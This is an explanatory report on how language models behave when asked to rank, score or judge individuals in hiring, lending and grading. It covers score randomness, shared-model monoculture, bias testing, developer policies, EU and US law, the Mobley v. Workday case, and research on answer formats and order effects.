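# How language models should behave when asked to rank or judge individual people

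## What it means to ask a language model to judge a person

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer written requests with more text. People increasingly use language models to judge other people. Recruiters ask which applicants deserve an interview, lenders ask whether a borrower seems likely to repay, teachers ask what mark a student should get, and private users ask about friends and colleagues. Often the model they use was not specialised for the task. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies screen résumés with unmodified general-purpose models, though reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

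People ask language models to judge individuals in a range of settings. A recruiter who needs a payroll clerk supplies the job advertisement and four applications, and asks the model to rank the applicants. A loan officer supplies an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and asks for a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan, with reasons. A teacher supplies a pupil's essay and a marking scheme, and asks for a mark out of 20. Someone in an ordinary chat says that two colleagues, Helen and Robert, have each offered to look after the office holiday fund, describes each in a sentence or two, and asks which of them is more trustworthy.

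The answers differ in form. A ranking only compares applicants, so even if all four are weak, one still comes first. A mark refers to a scale, and two pupils can get the same mark. The loan recommendation comes with reasons, which the law may require the lender to give the applicant. The question about Helen and Robert calls for a single name, and the model has almost no information to base it on.

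### The evidence and the person

If the payroll advertisement asks for two years' experience and a bookkeeping certificate, a model can judge the four applicants on the evidence supplied, and anyone who doubts the ranking can check the applications. Asking which applicant is the most honest calls for a judgment of the person, and four résumés contain almost no evidence of honesty. The same shift can happen in a classroom when a model goes from marking a pupil's essay to judging the pupil's intelligence. One essay, written in one afternoon and perhaps with help, is little evidence of how intelligent the pupil is.

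Honesty, intelligence and promise are dispositions that show over many situations. The text the model sees covers a few of those situations at best, and someone with an interest in the result has usually picked them. Applicants write their own résumés, and the user asking about Helen and Robert may have quarrelled with one of them last week. Often no later fact will settle whether the judgment was right. Lending is an awkward case because a loan decision does forecast what a person will do. But that forecast rests on a record of the same kind of behaviour, and the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repays.

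Real requests mix the two kinds of judgment. Job descriptions often ask for "hard" skills, which Castleman and colleagues describe as verifiable competencies, alongside "soft" ones such as passion or social awareness, which they call unmeasurable. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a plausible screening request for teaching posts. The model received the job requirements, a résumé and a transcript of interview answers. It had to summarise the candidate's qualifications in prose, then give scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). Experience can be checked against the résumé, but it is scored on the same scale as "fit", which could mean nearly anything.

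Some companies have tried to collect evidence about character directly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from the hiring firm pymetrics, which had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained an algorithm, which was not a language model, to tell the game records of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. A high score therefore meant roughly that an applicant played like current staff. Critics have questioned whether such personality tests give stable results and whether they predict success at work, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to settle either question. Two sentences in a chat window will not be better evidence of character than games designed to measure it.

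### How a model arrives at a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Scores are produced the same way. Suppose that when the model reaches the overall hiring recommendation, it gives a 4 a probability of 55%, a 3 a probability of 35% and a 5 a probability of 10%. The applicant will get a 4 most often, but the same application will get a 3 about one time in three.

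A model also writes a ranking one piece at a time, so each name depends on the names already written. Many current models write out some reasoning first, and the final score then depends on that reasoning, including any parts of it that vary by chance.

Nothing in the procedure defines what a score of 4 means. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a conventional screening algorithm learns from past applications that people have already rated, whereas a language model can produce recommendations from general instructions alone. The employer therefore doesn't know how a 4 from the model relates to job performance unless it checks how earlier applicants with that score did.

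Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the figures above don't change. At 0.5, they become roughly 70%, 28% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the applicant gets a 4.

At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains why the answers can still differ. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together, which depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can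 decide between them. Some models don't let the user control the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature it receives, and an error message that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows a small GPT-5 model rejecting every value except the default of 1.

A low temperature also hides the 35% chance of a 3, which was a sign that the case was close. At temperature zero, the employer sees a 4 on every attempt and may mistake this consistency for confidence. If the 4 is wrong, the model will repeat the error each time.

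### One model, many institutions

Recruiters at different firms misjudge people in different ways, so an applicant whom one recruiter underrates still has a chance at the other firms. Sharing a model removes much of that chance. If the model underrates a certain style of writing, it does so for every applicant or pupil who writes that way, wherever it is used. Researchers call this sharing "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses the same fully repeatable system with the same criteria, so each person gets an interview everywhere or nowhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kyle Behm, an applicant who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had seemingly detected his mental health condition and scored him lower for it.

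A milder version appears in the pymetrics data, which cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers. The algorithms rejected 42% of applications on average. If four such decisions were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. The observed rate also exceeded their own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, at every number of applications.

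Some of that excess may be deserved, since ten independent recruiters would also reject a weak applicant. In a simulation that partly answers this, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least favoured applicant got recommendations from 52 models. They also point to a large field experiment with fictitious applicants, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the reason for independent employers to agree.

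Buying language models from different suppliers helps less than one might hope, because the models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared some of the results with human ratings. The overlap was greater among the more accurate models. They then simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had picked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none, though some of these people may have been poorly suited to the job.

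Monoculture, in which all firms use the same model, does not reduce the number of jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm filled one post. The applicants who were hired got employers they liked better under a single shared model than under a mix of models, because applicants it ranked high could choose among several offers. The people it ranked low were worse off, and so were employers, who missed more of the best applicants.

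### Two kinds of validity

Judging well means two things, and Castleman and colleagues give a measure for each. The advertisement for the payroll job, for example, might require a bookkeeping certificate and two years' experience, and list knowledge of a certain payroll program as an advantage. Résumé A shows the certificate and the two years. Résumé B has everything relevant that A has, plus knowledge of the program, so a sound judge picks B. The first measure, *criterion validity*, is the share of such pairs in which the model picks the better résumé. A model that does so in 90 pairs out of 100 scores 0.90.

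If the payroll program is deleted from B, the two résumés differ only in the applicants' names and in that one applicant rows and the other sings in a choir. A sound judge would rate them equal. *Discriminant validity* is the share of such pairs in which the model either gives a tie or abstains, meaning it declines to choose. Many screening systems allow neither. In such a *forced choice*, the most one can ask is that each group of applicants wins about half the time over many equal pairs.

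Neither figure means much alone. A model that calls every pair a tie has perfect discriminant validity but is useless. One that always picks somebody may do well on unequal pairs, yet choose between equal candidates because of something irrelevant, such as a hobby. The definitions also cover only pairs in which one résumé contains everything relevant in the other, whereas most real rivals each have something the other lacks. Criterion validity here also differs from the usual sense in psychology, which would require measuring how the people hired went on to perform.

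### The correspondence test

The correspondence test, which is older than language models, is the standard way to find out whether something irrelevant sways a judgment. A decision maker receives written applications that are alike except for a cue such as the name. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 with applications from invented people.

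The researchers altered real résumés and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. They took distinctively Black and distinctively white first names from Massachusetts birth records, and people in public places in Chicago confirmed how the names came across. The researchers answered most job advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one. They then counted the calls and emails inviting the applicants to interview.

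Of the 2,435 résumés in each group, 9.65% of those with white-sounding names drew a callback, compared with 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. An applicant with a white-sounding name therefore needed about 10 applications to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black-sounding name needed about 15. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience would. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more. It raised their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, but raised the rate for applicants with Black-sounding names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

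No employer in this experiment saw the same résumé under two names, because that would have revealed the test. Names were assigned at random, so the résumés were alike only on average. A single advertisement therefore proves little. 83% of them drew no callback, and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding names. The test is cleaner with a language model, because the tester can send the same résumé twice in separate conversations and change only the name. Any systematic difference in the answers is a *name effect*. Gaebler and colleagues did this with real teaching applications, making eight versions of each to cover four racial groups and two sexes.

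The 2004 experiment has limits, most of which Bertrand and Mullainathan list themselves. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. It signaled race only through names, which some employers may not have noticed. The result also may not hold for other employers. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the field experiment that served as the comparison for pymetrics. They found a smaller average gap, 2.1 percentage points, and traced nearly half of the lost contacts to the fifth of companies that discriminated most. An average over many language models could similarly mislead an employer about the one it is about to buy.

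A screener can also pass a correspondence test and still judge applicants badly. One that chooses at random will pass, and so will one that deletes names first but still marks applicants down for a neighbourhood or school that acts as a *proxy*, a neutral-looking detail that carries information about race or another protected trait.

### What a model can answer

A model asked to judge a person can answer plainly, giving only the ranking or mark. It can explain the result by naming the parts of the application or essay that led to it. It can give the judgment with a caveat about its limits. It can also declare a tie or decline to judge.

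A model can abstain from choosing between two people by calling a tie or by refusing to judge. A tie means the evidence shows that they are equal, for example that two applicants meet the same requirements, and the recruiter can check this. The model refuses when it lacks the evidence to compare them. If nothing shows whether Helen or Robert is more trustworthy, calling them equally trustworthy would be as unfounded as picking one. The model can still suggest that two people sign for every withdrawal from the holiday fund. But abstaining doesn't help a recruiter when one applicant is plainly better than the rest.

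Whoever writes the request decides in advance which answers the model can give. If the form accepts only a whole number from 1 to 5, the model will enter one for "trustworthiness" just as it does for "years of experience", and people reading the spreadsheet won't be able to tell the two kinds of number apart.

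## What developers' rules and the law require

Developers' rules and the law both limit how an employer can design a screening request. The company that made the model publishes rules on how the model should behave and what customers may do with it, and the law adds duties that no wording of the request can remove. Employers, lenders and schools should work out what both require before they submit any applications to the model, because these requirements affect who must review its answer and what the institution must tell the applicant.

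### How developers want their models to behave

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 27, 2025 puts fairness among the "root" rules, which neither a business customer nor a private user can override. When a model helps with a decision, it should ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. It should show no preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires one, as with a minimum age for a service.

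OpenAI illustrates the rule with a marking task. A user asks for a score from 1 to 5 for Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and the model gives it a 5. When the user then submits the same proof under the name Maria, the model must give it a 5 again, and even a 4.5 would break the rule. This is a small correspondence test, and an easy one, because both proofs appear in the same conversation and the model can repeat its earlier score. It can't do that when a school sends each essay in a separate request.

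Neither the fairness rule nor the privacy rules require the model to refuse to rank applicants. A model must not hand out private information about people, even if it is available online. But it may summarise, classify and analyse sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as it adds no sensitive material. On a natural reading, the model can summarise a résumé that includes a home address for a recruiter, but it should not guess at an applicant's medical history from a gap in employment.

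The case of Helen and Robert, the two colleagues who offered to look after the holiday fund, is harder to match to a rule. In OpenAI's closest example, a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI wants the model to help the user think about what has changed, and counts a plain "yes" as a violation because it makes the decision for the user. The comparison is limited because a break-up depends largely on the user's own feelings, while trustworthiness is a fact about someone else. Under the honesty rule, which fits better, the model should by default be open about how confident it is. But that rule has a lower rank, and explicit instructions can override it.

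OpenAI has since updated the document on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes matter for a question like "which of them is more trustworthy?", which assumes that two short descriptions are enough to answer it. The notes list no change to the fairness rule, but they describe some edits only as small, without giving details.

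Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported its publication on January 21, 2026, and explained that Claude uses it during training to criticise and revise its own answers. The constitution relies mainly on general values, such as fair treatment and confidence that matches the evidence, and contains no procedure for hiring, lending or marking.

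Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Neither document is therefore evidence of what a model will do, so a school still has to run the Mike and Maria test itself.

### What customers may use the models for

Usage policies bind the customer, and a company that breaks one can lose access to the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the more detailed of the two main examples. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such documents.

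Anthropic allows customers to use Claude for decisions about people but treats many of these uses as high-risk. In employment, the high-risk uses include screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, and evaluating workers. In credit, they include approving or refusing a loan, setting its terms, and assessing creditworthiness for such a decision. In education, they include ranking applicants, deciding whether a student cheated, and grading an exam that determines admission, graduation or a professional qualification. Marking a routine essay would usually not count as high-risk.

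For every high-risk use, someone with the training or experience to evaluate that kind of output must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The institution must also tell the affected person clearly that AI helped produce the recommendation, though it need not name the model. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. The waiver does not cover loan approvals, so a lender cannot let Claude approve even easy cases without review.

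In an August 2025 update, Anthropic explained that these requirements then applied only where consumers saw the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. The current text covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, including a recruiter whose rankings applicants never see.

The requirements leave a gap because they exclude internal summaries and analysis that stop short of the final recommendation. If a recruiter reads Claude's summaries and never opens the résumés, a summary that omits someone's bookkeeping certificate can end that person's chances, even though Claude made no recommendation.

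OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include education, employment and credit. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI does not define adequate review or require reviewers to have any particular training, and the policies contain no general requirement to tell applicants that AI was used. OpenAI's business terms make customers solely responsible for checking that outputs are accurate and suitable for their purpose.

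Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 17, 2024 similarly bars customers from making automated decisions in high-risk fields without human supervision if those decisions materially harm people's rights. Google's examples of these fields include employment and finance, but not education.

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict judgments of character. OpenAI prohibits evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or "personal traits", including profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. It also prohibits inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, the first ban rules out scoring an applicant's honesty, even if a person reviews the score. It might also rule out the score for "professionalism" in the screening request that Gaebler and colleagues built. Yet the same policy allows employment decisions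 with human review, so it can't forbid every evaluation of an applicant, though it doesn't specify which ones are allowed. An employer is less likely to break these rules by asking for evidence of particular skills than by asking for a judgment of character.

Anthropic more narrowly bans giving people scores or ratings for trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". This wording would cover a manager who secretly asks Claude to rate Helen and Robert out of ten for trustworthiness. It less clearly covers someone asking in an ordinary chat which of them to trust, because the answer is a name and not a rating.

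### Is the use high-risk in the European Union?

The developers' policies are contract terms, which each developer can change or waive. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whichever model an institution uses. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes. The education entry covers more than Anthropic's, because evaluating learning outcomes can include marking ordinary coursework.

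A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Converting résumés into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a model that ranks applicants by suitability. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, reliability or economic situation.

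Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and any deployer that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies, and private lenders that score creditworthiness, must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first using a system. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision made with such a system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

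Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. These are much heavier than a deployer's and include risk management, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener could take on these duties, whereas one that buys a product sold for recruitment would normally remain a deployer.

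These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Some uses have been banned outright since February 2, 2025. One ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Another covers social scoring, but only where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated context. OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their traits has no such conditions, so a use can be lawful in Europe and still break OpenAI's policy.

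### When does a score count as a decision?

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in full. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant without human involvement are standard examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

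An institution might try to avoid the rule by having the model produce only a score and leaving the decision to an employee. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

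The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated, and the company that did know would have no duty to explain it.

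SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but the reasoning also applies to a language model. If a lender's staff are allowed to override the model but follow it in 99 cases out of 100, an employee's signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision. A lender that wants to rely on human involvement should record how often, and why, its staff depart from the model's recommendation. The section on abstention discusses whether human review works in practice.

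The same court later ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025) that people subject to such a decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough. The company could instead show how a change in the person's data would have changed the result. With a language model, it could rerun the application with a higher income, for example, but a single comparison would be unreliable because results vary randomly between runs.

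### Must a lender explain a refusal in the United States?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell applicants of their right to ask for them. Telling someone that they failed to reach a qualifying score, or did not meet the lender's internal standards, does not satisfy the rule.

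The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. These requirements apply even when the lender uses complicated technology.

Regulation B requires a lender to give the real reason for refusing credit. This is difficult when the lender uses a language model, which can produce plausible reasons for almost any refusal. "Too much debt relative to income" may be true of the applicant without being what produced the recommendation. A lender can comply much more easily by using fixed, documented criteria for the decision and asking the model only to put the result into plain language.

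The law also forbids lenders to treat applicants worse because of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. For decades, Regulation B also recognised *disparate impact*, which meant that a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, proposed to remove this test on the ground that the Act does not authorise it. The regulation's current text is therefore a safer reference than older compliance guides. Even if the test is removed, the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015, would still cover home loans, and some state laws would also apply.

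### What do city and state hiring laws add?

Rules for employers in the United States vary by jurisdiction. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

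The city defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A score counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal considerations can argue that the law doesn't apply. When the law applies, the audit compares selection rates or scores across sexes and racial groups, using the adverse impact ratio explained in the section on whole-system testing. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so a published audit is limited evidence that a tool is fair.

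Illinois has a broader rule, in force since January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, even unintentionally. They may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must give notice when they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require an audit, but an employer that has never tested its tool will struggle to tell whether it complies.

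California's regulations, which took effect on October 1, 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Under the regulations, a court can also consider whether an employer defending a claim tested for bias, how well it did so, and what it did about the results. An employer using a language model should therefore store the exact request, the model version and the output for each applicant, since it may not be able to reproduce them later.

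### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on who is liable when an employer buys its screening tool from someone else concerns Workday, a company whose software many employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and that every application failed. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

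Workday answered that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and made no hiring decisions. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had let Workday's software reject some candidates and advance others, which is a traditional part of hiring. A supplier of spreadsheets or email would not become an agent merely because employers used its product.

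In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join, unlike an ordinary class action. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its tools had not recommended. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the collective could be very large. In July 2025 the judge extended it to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, AI features that Workday had acquired.

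To get preliminary approval, Mobley only had to show that the applicants were plausibly in a similar position. The court left for later whether the tools discriminated. Once the two sides have exchanged evidence, a defendant can ask the court to break up the collective, typically by arguing that employers configured the tools so differently that the applicants have too little in common. The allegations remain unproven, and Workday denies them.

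The 2025 ruling centres on features such as one that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports how well they match, not on general-purpose language models. But the agent theory depends on the task the employer hands over, not the technology, so it could also apply to a vendor that builds a screening product on a language model. An employer remains responsible for its own hiring decisions even if the vendor is also liable, which is a good reason to insist on the right to test a product before signing the contract.

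## Choosing between scores, pairs and ranked lists, and handling order effects

An employer that is allowed to test a screening model must still decide what kind of answer to request. A recruiter choosing among four applicants for a payroll clerk job could ask the model whether each one should get an interview, ask for a score out of 100 for each, or ask for a ranking of all four in one request. Even with the same résumés, a missing qualification can affect the model's answer in one format but not in another.

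### Six forms of judgment

A yes or no is the easiest answer to act on, but it gives the model the most power. The model decides how much a missing bookkeeping certificate matters and where to draw the line, and the recruiter sees neither decision. A rating from 1 to 5 shows a little more. A score from 0 to 100 can separate applicants who would tie on a coarser scale, and it lets the employer choose the cutoff.

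A finer scale is not always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares score ranges on six collections of grading tasks. Models agreed most closely with human graders on a scale of 0 to 5 and least closely on 0 to 10.

With a checklist, the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and a rule written by the employer turns the marks into a decision. A recruiter can check "bookkeeping certificate: present" against the résumé in seconds, but can't check a score of 72 that way. A checklist also helps a lender that must give the real reasons for a refusal.

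When a model chooses between two people, it only has to judge which résumé is stronger and doesn't need a stable idea of what a score of 72 means. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which pair choices matched human judgments better than separate scores did. It also notes that pair choices respond more to length and tone than separate scores do, and that they can be circular, with Ann beating Ben, Ben beating Cara and Cara beating Ann. A ranked list avoids circular results and needs only one request, but the model has to compare all the applicants at once.

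Comparing people can also inflate trivial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models judged written answers, distracting features reversed about 35% of their choices between two answers, but only 9% of judgments based on separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores that differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the models had to choose, they still picked winners, but their picks often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

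Something similar may happen with people. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented freelancers one at a time for software projects, then rank random groups of three, and estimated each attribute's share of the judgment. In the rankings, matching skills counted for far more than anything else. Compared with the separate scores, experience and platform reputation lost weight, while female or Arabic first names, education and the prestige of former employers gained weight. The researchers suggest that a detail with almost no influence on a separate score can still decide the order of two similar profiles. This was a preliminary analysis of one older model, but it gives employers a reason not to assume that a model with fair scores will also produce fair rankings.

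### Which forms register a missing qualification?

The most direct comparison is in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), which used 14 job descriptions from India in computing, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé that met every requirement and offered nothing extra. The researchers then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. For example, they removed evidence of SQL, a language for querying databases, from one version of a software engineer's résumé and added experience with Docker, a packaging tool, to another. This produced 15 versions for each job, or 210 résumés. Four models with publicly available weights judged each résumé 20 times at temperature zero.

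Fifteen specialists checked whether the edits made the résumés weaker or stronger as intended. They saw the baseline beside an edited version with the change highlighted, which made their task easier than a recruiter's normal one. About 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended direction. Some of the "weaker" résumés were therefore not obviously weaker, and even a good model might not react to every edit.

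The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's average judgment fell after the researchers removed required qualifications.

| Model | One missing: yes/no | One missing: 1–5 | One missing: 0–100 | Three missing: yes/no | Three missing: 1–5 | Three missing: 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
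| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 79% | 93% | 100% |

The yes-or-no form did worst throughout. Removing three requirements made Nemotron less likely to shortlist the applicant in only two of the 14 jobs. For the software engineer, removing three requirements lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but MiniMax shortlisted that version every time, so an employer who saw only the yes or no would have had no sign that anything was missing.

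The measure favors the 0–100 scale because it counts even a tiny drop in the average. A score that drifted at random would fall in about half the jobs, while a model that always answers "yes" would never show a drop. The 79% for one missing requirement (11 of 14 jobs) is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The results for three missing requirements are much harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the individual scores also make little sense. In the researchers' statistical model, removing the SQL evidence lowered the software engineer's score by almost 20 points with GPT-OSS, while removing the evidence of automated testing lowered it by less than 4. With DeepSeek, removing the testing evidence raised the score by about 2 points, although testing was a requirement.

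When given a checklist, the models only had to report whether each qualification was in the résumé. All four reliably noticed the added qualifications, but the share of missing requirements they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. Perhaps the models inferred the missing skill from the rest of the résumé, such as three years of similar work. An employer can guard against this by requiring the model to quote the line that supports each qualification it marks as present, and using ordinary software to check that the line occurs in the résumé.

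### A 65 can pass with one model and fail with another

Using scores also requires choosing a cutoff. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced the model's own yes-or-no answers. They measured fit by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of shortlisted cases that score above the cutoff and the share of rejected cases that score below it.

The best cutoff was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A score of 65 would pass with the first two models and fail with the other two. An employer that switches models but keeps its old cutoff could therefore change who gets an interview, even if the job requirements stay the same.

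Even the best cutoff reached a balanced accuracy of only 78% for DeepSeek and 80% for GPT-OSS, so each model's scores often conflicted with its own recommendations. A close match would show only that two outputs of the same model agree, not that either identifies people who can do the job. The employer needs to set the cutoff using applications that its own staff have already judged, separately for each type of job, and reset it whenever the model changes.

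### The weaker résumé can win by coming last

All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but their form allowed ties, so some of the missing choices may have been ties. Either way, the stronger applicant lost a deserved win because of the résumé's position in the request.

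The researchers also showed each model lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was still the most likely choice overall, but the models were most likely to choose it when it was last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

Order effects are changes in a judgment caused only by the order in which people are listed. They matter most when an employer always uses the same order. If applications arrive in alphabetical order, an applicant's surname helps or hurts them every time.

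### Strong candidates, weak candidates and the middle position

In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), Yin, Vardi and Choudhary examined how order effects depend on the quality of the candidates. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents at four levels of quality. For each level, they picked pairs in which neither résumé consistently won. They showed every pair in both orders, with different names attached, and forced the model to choose one name.

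The table shows how often each model chose the first résumé at a temperature of 1. Each résumé came first equally often, so without an order effect every figure would be close to 50%, whichever résumé was better.

| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

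All three models favoured the first résumé when comparing the best ones, but always chose the second when comparing weak ones. The models switched to the second at different levels of quality, as the row for good résumés shows.

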